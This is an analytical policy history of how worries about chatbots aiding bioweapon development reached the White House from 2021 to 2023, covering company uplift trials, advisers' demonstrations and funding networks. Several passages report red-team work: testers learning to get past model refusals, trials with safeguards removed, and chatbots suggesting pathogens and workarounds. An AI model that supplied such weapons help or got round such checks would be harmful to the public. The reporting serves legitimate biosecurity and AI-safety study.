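When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. It stressed that this was a precaution. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year Claude went from scoring below leading experts on a virology troubleshooting test to scoring comfortably above them. It also describes a trial in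 which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and contained far fewer critical failures.

That is close to what Amodei had predicted about knowledge. He had forecast what models would do without safeguards. Because companies have since added safeguards, a trial with them turned off is a better test of his forecast than the absence of an attack, which is weak evidence either way.

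The evidence from real laboratories was much weaker. In a 2024 pilot study, Anthropic had people carry out basic biology tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and saw no benefit from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, even without Claude, which made the company suspect that hands-on skill is less of an obstacle than many people think. The pilot had only eight participants and used simple tasks, so its results were largely inconclusive, and Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger study. The 2025 results support the phrase "all the missing pieces" only for planning and book knowledge.

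Anthropic was also judging its own forecast, but it was not the only company that was alarmed. Nolan reported in June 2025, in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*, that OpenAI expected its coming models to carry a higher risk of helping someone develop a biological weapon. A year later, the chief executives of both companies and the head of Microsoft's AI division sent a warning to Congress, which Fortune covered in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026). In 2023 Altman had mentioned biology when a senator pressed him, so OpenAI's public position had moved a long way towards Anthropic's.

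In July 2026, as Amodei's three years ran out, researchers still mostly spoke of catastrophe as a future event. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to prevent it. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and biological weapons were only one possible cause. In September, Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) reported an AI safety expert's warning of a coming "'Mythos' moment" for biology. Mythos is the Anthropic model that can find security flaws in most software, and the phrase implies that nothing so dramatic had yet happened in biology.

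## The case that governments held the concern first

Officials already feared biological weapons when company leaders warned them about the threat in 2023. The United States had adopted a national biodefence strategy in 2018, and the White House issued a new version six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On the view that governments led, AI was one more route to a danger that officials had worked on for years, and the companies only gave them a new example of it.

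### Biodefence policy before ChatGPT

The pandemic had made biology a much more urgent subject. President Biden signed three biodefence documents in October 2022, after Covid-19 had killed more than a million Americans, according to Reuters' *Coronavirus pandemic prompts Biden to focus on biological threats* (2022). One was the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Countering Biological Threats, Enhancing Pandemic Preparedness* (2022), known as NSM-15, which made countering biological threats a top national security priority. Biden wrote in it that few other threats could do "catastrophic and potentially existential" harm on such a scale and so quickly.

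The new strategy, the White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022), is largely about outbreaks, vaccines and protective equipment, but it also covers deliberate attacks. Officials wrote that several terrorist groups had tried to get biological weapons and that biotechnology was making such weapons easier to develop. They expected progress in the life sciences to "expand the number of individuals with relevant skills". Nine months later, Amodei told senators of a similar fear that know-how would reach people who lacked it, though he expected this to happen through chatbots rather than through advances in biology.

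Officials had also settled on one of the main remedies. In the strategy, they assigned five agencies to improve the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, five months before OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4. When Sandbrink recommended gene synthesis screening in 2023 as a safeguard against the misuse of AI, the US government already planned to strengthen it.

Biden had also set deadlines for intelligence on biological threats. In NSM-15, he gave the director of national intelligence 180 days, until mid-April 2023, to report on who might attack and by what methods. A month before that memorandum, in *Executive Order 14081* (2022), on biotechnology, he had asked the director for classified assessments of foreign threats within 240 days, by about 10 May 2023. Both deadlines fell within weeks of Casagrande's White House briefing. If intelligence analysts wrote about chatbots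 for either deadline, officials could have become concerned without help from the companies. Outsiders can't tell, because Biden wanted the biotechnology assessments classified and asked for the NSM-15 report to go to his national security adviser and the heads of agencies.

On 2 March 2023, Biden signed another memorandum, on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. This was six days before Matheny spoke to the Senate and twelve days before OpenAI released GPT-4. The White House's *President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum to Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023) lists eight aims for preventing such terrorism, and the sixth is to better anticipate and manage "emerging technology" that could make it possible. The idea already had support in both parties. The first Trump White House's *National Strategy for Countering WMD Terrorism* (2018) had attributed the growing threat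 partly to the spread of dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses.

### What the AI commission wrote in 2021

None of this shows that officials connected biological weapons with AI. The best evidence that some people in government did so before 2022 is the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary advisory body that Congress set up. In 2021, its commissioners listed biotechnology as the fifth of five threats from AI, and warned in NSCAI's *Defending America in the AI Era* that AI might allow someone to engineer a pathogen for lethality. The commission's executive director had already written that it took no leap of imagination to foresee "a pathogen engineered for lethality and deployed as a weapon". The Future of Life Institute (2020), which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, quoted the remark in its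 comments to the commission.

The commissioners wanted security agencies to give biosecurity a higher profile. They also asked the government to update the national biodefence strategy, because AI would speed up biotechnology. The same chapter recommended dedicated red teams that would try to break AI systems and make them "violate rules for appropriate behavior", which is roughly what OpenAI paid its testers to do in 2022. But the commissioners wanted red teams to protect AI systems from attack, and they did not suggest testing the systems on biology.

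So an official body had tied AI to biological weapons two years before Matheny or Amodei did so in the Senate. This is the best evidence for the view that governments led, but those who credit outside advisers can cite it too, because Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission and Matheny was a member.

The commissioners also worried about a different danger than Anthropic later did. They thought of AI as a tool for engineering pathogens, and mostly had rival states in mind as its users. Much of what they wrote about biotechnology concerns China, particularly the genetic data that a Chinese company had collected.

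The commissioners did know about language models. In a January 2021 draft, NSCAI listed writing human-like text and answering questions among the useful things AI could do, citing the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. The chapter on threats mentions machine-written text only as a source of propaganda. The commissioners wrote about both engineered pathogens and machines that answer questions, but did not connect the two. That was reasonable in 2021, since Casagrande thought he would have called the risk low even in 2022, when the models were better. But it suggests that the idea of a chatbot teaching an attacker was not obvious, even to people who knew both AI and national security well.

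### What governments knew about weapons

Governments have an advantage in judging whether a model's answer is dangerous, because doing so requires knowing which answers would work. The United States once had its own biological weapons programme, and officials have studied other countries' programmes for decades.

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, recalled employees of AI companies telling him that their company did not have much expertise in "the intersection between AI and bio". They were grateful, he said, when the government could bring in experts from the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense. He made these remarks in a public interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *International AI Policy* (2024).

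Buchanan's recollection probably describes 2024 better than 2023. He was explaining the work of the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up to support the 2023 executive order and which tested models with the companies' agreement. He also had 42 days left in office and wanted the next administration to continue the work, so he had a reason to stress how much the companies valued it. In any case, a company can lack biologists and still be the first to suspect a problem. Anthropic had few ways to check its suspicion, which is presumably why it went to Gryphon.

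Buchanan acknowledged that the government had understood nuclear weapons, space flight and the early internet better than many officials understood frontier AI, because it had paid to develop those earlier technologies. He also said the government had "very little control over what companies put out". When OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, no official, however much they knew about weapons, could have found out how much biology the model had learned unless OpenAI gave them access.

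The government can lose its advantage as well. In 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the second Trump administration had removed the entire staff of the White House pandemic office, which reopened that spring as Ebola spread in Africa. The administration had also closed the National Security Council's health security unit and broken up parts of two other bodies that dealt with biological threats.

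### How officials later described their thinking

Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, Biden's homeland security adviser, gave the fullest official account of how the government's concern about biological threats changed. In a May 2024 speech, available as the White House's *Ash Carter Exchange Remarks as Prepared*, she said that officials had once been "most focused on state-based bio threats" but now also had to prepare for terrorists, because models such as ChatGPT might help people with less scientific training to manipulate biology. She described the biotechnology order, NSM-15, the memorandum on terrorism and the AI order together as parts of the administration's response to advances in biology and computing.

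This is good evidence that the people responsible for biodefence saw AI as part of their job by 2024. It is weaker evidence about early 2023, because a series of separate decisions can look like a single plan afterwards. When Sherwood-Randall presented the terrorism memorandum in March 2023, she emphasised nuclear security, saying that Russia's actions had "upended conventional thinking" about it, according to NTI, the anti-proliferation group that hosted the event. HSToday reported that she also described terrorists as more scattered and more ideologically varied than before, but it presented the strategy as one for keeping nuclear and radioactive material out of their hands.

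Her account also slightly overstates how sharp the change was. Officials had written about biological terrorism in 2018 and again in 2022, so they were already thinking about attackers other than states before ChatGPT. The change was probably in their estimate of how many people could carry out an attack.

Buchanan made a broader claim to CBS, AlterNet reported, saying that the Biden administration had been "very alert" to what AI could do in biology. He was advising Anthropic by then, which gives him ties to both sides of the argument. As evidence, he cited the long section on biology in the executive order of October 2023. The order came seven months after OpenAI's system card and three months after Amodei's testimony, so it can't show that officials were alert before the companies were.

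### No chatbots in the biodefence documents

Officials did not name AI as a danger in the public parts of any of the four biodefence documents from the six months or so before GPT-4.

| Date | Document | What officials wrote about AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Biotechnology order | Three mentions, all of AI as a useful tool |
| October 2022 | National Biodefense Strategy and its plan | Nothing |
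| October 2022 | NSM-15 | Nothing |
| March 2023 | Fact sheet on the terrorism memorandum | "Emerging technology", without naming AI |

AI's omission from the strategy is the most surprising. The AI commission had asked the government to update the strategy because it expected AI to speed up biotechnology. The government updated it the following year and left AI out. Covid-19 is the most likely explanation, since officials wrote the strategy mainly to prevent another pandemic like it. But if the link between AI and biological weapons had been a settled concern inside the White House in October 2022, the strategy would have been the obvious place to include it.

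The terrorism memorandum is harder to judge. *Biden signs classified memo with new guidelines for radioactive, nuclear-material nonproliferation* (Leone, 2023) reports that the full text is classified, so officials may have discussed AI in parts that outsiders can't read. The public summary suggests other priorities, since two of Biden's three broad goals concern nuclear and radioactive material.

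The White House had an AI policy before ChatGPT, as Buchanan pointed out in his CSIS interview. In October 2022, the same month as the biodefence strategy, it published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The blueprint covered problems such as algorithms that unfairly decide who gets credit, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a 2023 profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran White House AI policy. Buchanan and his interviewer discussed the chip controls as a response to China's military, including its nuclear weapons. Buchanan did not connect either policy with biological weapons, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the administration saw AI and biology as one problem at the time.

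### What worried the White House in 2023

ChatGPT's release gave officials a reason to reconsider, but top White House officials seem to have worried first about deception. In the spring of 2023, Reed met three people from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group he had helped to found, including Tristan Harris, who had once worked on design ethics at Google. They told him that new AI tools would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said that voice cloning kept him up at night, and that the meeting hardened his view that the country had to prepare for AI's effect on "our ability to tell what's real and what's not".

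Biden's own worries seem to have been similar. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes months of meetings in which the president saw fake images of himself and his dog and heard cloned voices. He prioritized labelling AI-generated content and wanted to protect older people from callers who imitate their relatives. The article does not mention biology. In Reed's profile, even the national security officials are preoccupied with Chinese and Russian interest in using AI in military operations rather than with biology, although they feared that those abilities could spread to terrorists.

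Reed said that the White House worried about do-it-yourself bioweapons but that "we're just as worried about what scammers can do". He was probably very worried about bioweapons, or at least expected his listener to be, since he used them to show how much scams worried him. But someone who had led a turn to biosecurity would hardly have described his priorities that way in the week of the executive order, when he had every reason to advertise what was in it.

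There is some reason to discount what Reed told reporters. A former colleague said he wanted to tell a story about AI that the American public could understand, and a cloned voice on the telephone is much easier to explain than a gap in an attacker's knowledge. Biden's executive order is just as ambiguous. Its opening paragraph in the Federal Register lists fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation first and national security last. Buchanan later described the order as covering "some national security, but not a ton". Yet Boak and O'Brien noted that an official told reporters the safety and security tasks had the earliest deadlines. Biology may therefore have mattered more to the officials who drafted the details than to those who explained the order to the public.

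The cabinet had at least heard of the problem by the summer. At a meeting where its members tried out ChatGPT, one participant asked it to make a bioweapon, which it couldn't do. This is a good sign that the idea had reached the highest level of government, but the participant could have got it from Matheny's testimony, Casagrande's briefing or OpenAI's card, all of which came earlier.

Typing one question into a model was a nearly worthless test of what it could answer. OpenAI had trained its models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks much the same whether or not the model could have answered. A cabinet member whose question was refused might even have been reassured. Gryphon's experts had to learn how to get past such refusals.

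In July 2023, senators introduced bills on AI and biosecurity. A bill is stronger evidence of concern than a question at a hearing, because a senator has to decide what the government should do and put it in writing. But these bills came four months after Matheny warned a Senate committee and two months after Altman testified, so the timing is at least as consistent with senators responding to outsiders as with their having thought of the problem themselves. The bills also came too late to have prompted the White House commitments of 21 July, because officials had asked the companies for proposals in May.

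### An old fear of biology and a new fear of chatbots

Whether governments held the concern first depends on which concern is meant. The older concern was that biology was getting easier. Officials responded by trying to control dangerous materials, oversee laboratories, screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare vaccines. The newer concern was that a general-purpose product that anyone could use at home might teach people how to do harm. A government could have all the older measures in place without ever examining a chatbot. The newer concern called for different measures, such as testing models before release and training them to refuse harmful requests.

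Sandbrink distinguished the risks of chatbots from those of biological design tools. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) called the two risks diffusion, the spread of knowledge to more people, and amplification, an increase in what experts can do. In 2021 the AI commission wrote mainly about amplification, with AI as the cause. The 2022 biodefence strategy discussed diffusion, but with biotechnology as the cause. The concern that Anthropic took to officials in 2023 was diffusion caused by AI. Before ChatGPT, the US government had published one document on AI as a cause and another on diffusion as a risk, but neither combined the two.

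The old concern still mattered a great deal because it gave officials a vocabulary, a staff and a set of remedies. It probably also explains why they took warnings about biology so seriously amid dozens of other complaints about AI. Less than eight months passed between ChatGPT's release and the White House commitments, which would be very fast for a government learning a subject from nothing. Biodefense specialists outside government have similarly added AI to their existing work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel, published a national plan against biological threats in 2021. Its AI update, *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), cites trials in which people with modest scientific training planned much better with a frontier model's help.

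An official who had worked on the 2022 strategy already believed that biological weapons could be catastrophic and that more and more people would have the skills to make them. To share Anthropic's worry, that official only had to accept that a chatbot could supply some of those skills. In early 2023, the people with the best evidence for this worked at AI companies or had tested models for them.

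## The case that outside advisers persuaded both companies and officials

Some of the people with the best evidence in early 2023 worked with both companies and officials. Casagrande's consultancy tested models for Anthropic, and he briefed White House officials during the same months. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), helped prepare that briefing and has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. On the view that outside advisers led the turn, companies and officials became worried at about the same time because they were listening to the same specialists.

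This view is most convincing where a specialist was worried before either side asked for help, as Esvelt was. In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release, he testified to a House subcommittee about pandemics as weapons. Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, called them a largely unappreciated challenge for national security. Casagrande is a weaker example because testing models for Anthropic was what alarmed him about chatbots, though he already knew about biological weapons as a former United Nations weapons inspector.

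### The box of test tubes

Bloomberg and The New York Times have both described the White House briefing, and their accounts conflict. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a post on a blog for chemists, reprints a long extract from Bloomberg's August 2024 story. In Bloomberg's version, Anthropic left Casagrande free to tell the government what he had found. He asked Esvelt to buy the ingredients of a pathogen that Claude had suggested. Casagrande then packed a dozen test tubes into a small black box and carried it into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the West Wing.

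The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help, filled the test tubes himself and packed them in a box, which an unnamed colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks.

| | Bloomberg | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Claude | ChatGPT |
| Who packed the box | Casagrande | Esvelt |
| Who took it to officials | Casagrande | A colleague of Esvelt's |
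| When | April 2023 | 2023, "nearly three years" before the article |

April 2023 is the best-supported date for the demonstration. Bloomberg dates it to that month in its podcast and to spring in its article. The Times wrote at the end of April 2026 that it had happened "nearly three years ago", which literally means May 2023 or later. But one of the photographs in the Times article dates from 3 April, so the phrase may have been written some weeks before publication.

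If they used Claude, the demonstration grew out of Anthropic's study, and the company deserves part of the credit. Esvelt could have prepared it without any company's permission if they used ChatGPT, which was publicly available. Both accounts may be partly right, since Casagrande could have started from Claude's answers while Esvelt put similar questions to ChatGPT. Bloomberg seems to have relied mostly on Casagrande and the Times on Esvelt, which would explain why each man has the larger part in one of the stories. Where they conflict, Bloomberg is slightly more likely to be right, because it published 16 months after the event and the Times published three years after it.

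The box worked better as persuasion than as evidence of what chatbots could do. Its contents were not infectious, and turning them into anything dangerous would have taken skilled laboratory work. Esvelt, a professional who had been warning about such weapons for years, could presumably have bought the same things without a chatbot. Officials therefore learned that the ingredients were easy to get, but much less about how far a chatbot would help a beginner. Chemjobber wrote, "God it's easy to fool non-scientists," and thought a university library would probably be more useful to an attacker.

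The demonstration seems to have persuaded its audience. Bloomberg reported that it alarmed White House officials and alerted them to the danger, though an official's own account of changing his or her mind would be better evidence than a journalist's description. The timing is consistent with this, since officials asked the AI companies the next month for the proposals that led to the July commitments.

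### The academic warnings of 2022 and 2023

Outside advisers also published their warnings. The earliest important one appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and dealt with chemicals and a specialised design tool. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that used AI to look for new medicines. The researchers had its software optimise for harm, and within hours it had designed thousands of molecules that appeared to be at least as toxic as a known nerve agent (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022, *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*). The result existed only on a computer, but King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called it a "wake-up call"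 for the industry.

Governments played a large part in this warning. The experiment began as a thought experiment for a conference organised by the Swiss government's laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as the company's head explained to the US National Academies (Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*). Switzerland had started the conference series in 2014 to monitor how advances in chemistry and biology affected the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. The US National Institutes of Health had also supported the research with grants.

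Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the researchers then briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on their findings. Matheny held a post in that office during his time in the White House, which ended in June 2022. Nothing shows that he attended the briefing, but he may have heard about the experiment while working there. If so, he had a concrete example of AI designing weapons well before he warned the Senate about AI-designed pathogens in March 2023.

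In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", "as if we didn't already have enough of them". The objection has some merit, because an attacker who can't make a known chemical weapon gains little from a list of new ones, but it is weaker for biology. Sandbrink argued that chemicals can do only limited harm because they don't spread from person to person, while a newly designed pathogen might be worse than anything in nature.

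The first of these papers to focus on chatbots came from Esvelt's group in June 2023. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) described an MIT course exercise in which students with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots whether they could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested pathogens, outlined how someone might obtain them and offered ways to get around a lack of skill. Esvelt and his co-authors concluded that chatbots would make pandemic pathogens widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

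That conclusion went well beyond the evidence. No group of students tried the same task with a search engine alone, so the exercise did not measure uplift. Planning on paper is also much easier than laboratory work. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, complained about a study of this kind in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from around the end of 2023, saying that anyone could find the same material with Google.

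Sandbrink's paper appeared the same month and cited both Urbina's experiment and the MIT exercise. His main evidence was that several past weapons programmes had failed because their staff lacked knowledge at crucial points, even when they had the equipment. He thought a chatbot might have supplied some of that knowledge. He wanted outside experts to test the most capable models before release, and suggested that developers limit access to the most sensitive scientific tools to verified users.

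He also saw a danger in making biological weapons look easy. He noted that al-Qaeda began serious work on one only after American officials had commented publicly on the risk. This is a good reason for advisers to give warnings in private, so the public record probably leaves out much of what they did.

The two papers from June 2023 came too late to have started the concern. By then OpenAI had published its weapons tests, Anthropic's study was months old and Casagrande had been to the White House. The papers could still have influenced the July commitments, but they should not count as independent warnings, since Sandbrink used the MIT exercise as evidence. In November, Semafor found the same fear among officials, AI companies, RAND and an Oxford researcher, but the weight of their agreement depends on how many of them had evidence of their own.

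Biosecurity specialists did not all agree. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Semafor that nobody could predict how a new pathogen would behave among people. Semafor's reporter noticed that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned such objections. If outside advisers led the turn to biosecurity, they were only some of the field's specialists.

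### Open Philanthropy's grants and fellowships

Open Philanthropy funded many of the organisations involved. The funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and prioritises preventing catastrophes. Politico investigated Open Philanthropy's grants in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023.

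| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | AI safety |
| Before its 2019 launch | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | Founding the centre |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support |
| January 2022 | 15 policy fellows and some of their hosts | $2.9 million | Work on AI or biosecurity policy |
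| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training, research on China and other work |

Three of these grants, worth $26 million, went to RAND within seven months, and Matheny could decide how to spend them. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* shows that he put the October money into a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Little of this spending is specifically about biology.

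The fellowships began ten months before ChatGPT came out. According to Open Philanthropy, ten of the first 15 fellows joined think tanks and other organisations outside government, including two at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The other five went to a senator's office, a Senate subcommittee, the Defense Department, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency. None went to the White House. The foundation described the posts as concerned with "AI or biosecurity policy", which shows that it cared about both subjects early but not that it had connected them.

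By October 2023, a new organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was running the fellowship scheme and had placed fellows with all three senators who were helping Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, prepare AI legislation. Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearings with Altman and Amodei, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. His office told Politico that he made his own decisions. The office of another senator, Todd Young, said that its biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy.

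Open Philanthropy's interests may help explain why biology got so much attention among the hazards of AI. The foundation had funded the Johns Hopkins centre since 2016 and OpenAI since 2017. AI and biosecurity researchers who might otherwise never have met shared a funder that thought both subjects could involve catastrophe. This explanation is only an inference, but it fits what happened better than the idea that the money was simply meant to help Anthropic, because a funder with that aim could have picked any frightening hazard.

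The Johns Hopkins centre did bring the two sides together on 29 November 2023, at a meeting of 51 people that included representatives of six AI companies and White House officials (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2023). They discussed what rules were needed beyond the executive order President Biden had signed a month earlier. The centre said that Open Philanthropy had not paid for the meeting. The meeting is good evidence that outside advisers could get both sides to meet, but the turn to biosecurity had already taken place.

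### Matheny's and Buchanan's careers

Matheny's career connects nearly all of these institutions. He was the founding director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. He then oversaw technology and national security policy in the White House before becoming head of RAND. In September 2023 he also became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed the post for conflicts of interest and that Matheny had no financial stake in the company.

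He warned the Senate in March, one month before RAND's first grant of 2023 and six months before he joined the trust, so neither can have been a reason for officials to listen to him then. His ties to Open Philanthropy, however, went back to 2019.

Buchanan was directing a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity when Matheny brought him into the White House to help develop its AI policy, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained. He later became Biden's adviser on AI and then advised Anthropic. Matheny hired him under a 1970 law that lets the government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers funded his position, whereas Open Philanthropy funded the fellows in Congress.

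The Examiner's main example of Buchanan's influence is his help in designing the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep in 2025. That example is also not about biology. The documents show how someone from CSET came to shape AI policy, but they don't show that he or Matheny made biological weapons a higher priority for the White House.

### The charge of undue influence

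Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He told Politico that the network was drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination, and towards "speculative science fiction". Raji thought that licences for advanced AI, which some of the funded experts favoured, would entrench the few companies able to meet the conditions. Anthropic was one of those companies, and Moskovitz had invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021.

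Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to the companies. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grants on AI policy and recommended the October gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive. Sam Altman of OpenAI had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

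Moskovitz replied that he had invested for the sake of safety and would give any profit to charity. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that strict rules for the most advanced models would cost the big companies more than their smaller rivals. The second claim is doubtful, because a rule can cost a large company more money and still help it if smaller companies can't afford to comply.

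Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or select people for their beliefs about long-term risks. But Open Philanthropy said, in a document last updated in August 2022, that the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks". This suggests that people who already worried about catastrophe were more likely to apply. The foundation also welcomed "ideological diversity" in the same document, so the document does not show that the programme turned doubters away.

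In 2024, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, wrote in letters to federal agencies that large AI companies were influencing the administration's policy "from the inside", and he named Moskovitz. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethical rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner also reported the view that rich donors' preferences get extra weight in policy debates even when the donors only support people who already agree with them.

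The accusation has since moved from the funder to the company. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic's Jack Clark about his fears for the future of AI.

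### What shared money and staff can show

Shared funding is good evidence that advisers had the opportunity to persuade officials, because it shows who worked in which offices and whose ideas officials were likely to hear. It can also affect which questions researchers study, even if no donor gives an order. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University who had worked at the Johns Hopkins centre, told Politico for *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that her superiors there had pressed researchers to describe problems as catastrophic in order to win future grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" Open Philanthropy's first grant.

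Fear of funders may also have kept some doubters quiet. Two biosecurity researchers told Politico that they had seen little or no evidence that AI models would significantly raise the risk. They spoke only anonymously because they feared retaliation from groups that funded their organisations. The fear may have been unfounded, but if others shared it, the public record makes specialists look more united than they were.

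Shared funding is much weaker evidence that anyone was taking instructions. If Open Philanthropy had been directing its grantees for Anthropic's benefit, the grantees and Anthropic should have wanted the same laws, but they disagreed about licensing. Matheny recommended that Congress consider licences for advanced AI. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with him in the White House, sent a detailed licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff. Two months later Clark wrote on Twitter that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Altman, whose company had received a grant from Open Philanthropy but competed with Anthropic, supported licensing.

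Open Philanthropy's circle was not the only source of the concern. Urbina's experiment came from a drug company and a Swiss conference. Hendrix's *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons* notes that Filippa Lentzos, one of the experiment's authors, had already warned in December 2020 that new technology might allow biological weapons to target particular groups of people. The foundation's money probably spread the idea in Washington and gave more people time to work on it.

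The best evidence that outside advisers persuaded officials comes from people who heard them. In September 2023 Alstott testified to a Senate panel about the dangers of AI, emphasizing biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But "underscored" suggests that he was already frightened, and he made the remark two months after the White House commitments.

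There is less evidence that advisers persuaded the companies. Anthropic approached Casagrande, and OpenAI chose its own testers, although it may have got the idea of testing biology from academics. The New York Times did not say when Esvelt consulted for the two companies. If it was after the spring of 2023, his advice can't explain why they started. A senior Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, so the company may not have needed much persuading by outsiders, and "outside adviser" is a slightly misleading term for people that close to it.

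Advisers' influence on the companies is easier to see in later years. In 2023 Amodei's written requests to the Senate left out gene synthesis screening, which biosecurity specialists had long favoured. In June 2026 the heads of leading AI companies joined Esvelt and other scientists in a letter asking Congress to require such screening, according to Fortune and the Foundation for American Innovation's *In support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

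Companies could still hire a specialist and follow only part of the advice. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has also advised the federal government, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025. Its answers about planning an attack disturbed him so much that he went for a walk to clear his head. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were not enough.

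## Who wrote the White House commitments and the executive order

The White House commitments of July 2023 and the executive order of October turned the worry about biology into American policy. Advisers had access to both companies and officials, but that does not show whose ideas went into the two texts. If companies led, the passages on biology should mostly describe what OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing. If outside advisers led, those passages should resemble proposals that specialists had published and no company had yet carried out. Anything that neither group had done or proposed is probably the government's own contribution.

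### From the May meeting to the July text

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Harris and nine senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden dropped in. The official White House summary (2023) lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. They mainly discussed how open the companies were about their systems, and how to test those systems and protect them from attackers. The summary does not mention biology, although Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, attended.

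Biden told the executives he hoped they could "educate us" about what would best protect society, according to The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI*. The companies were to return in a month with ideas for rules. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* reports that Bruce Reed's office then worked with them to put together a document of what they might agree to. Some critics thought the result toothless, and officials answered that it was all they could do in a month, although it took eleven weeks.

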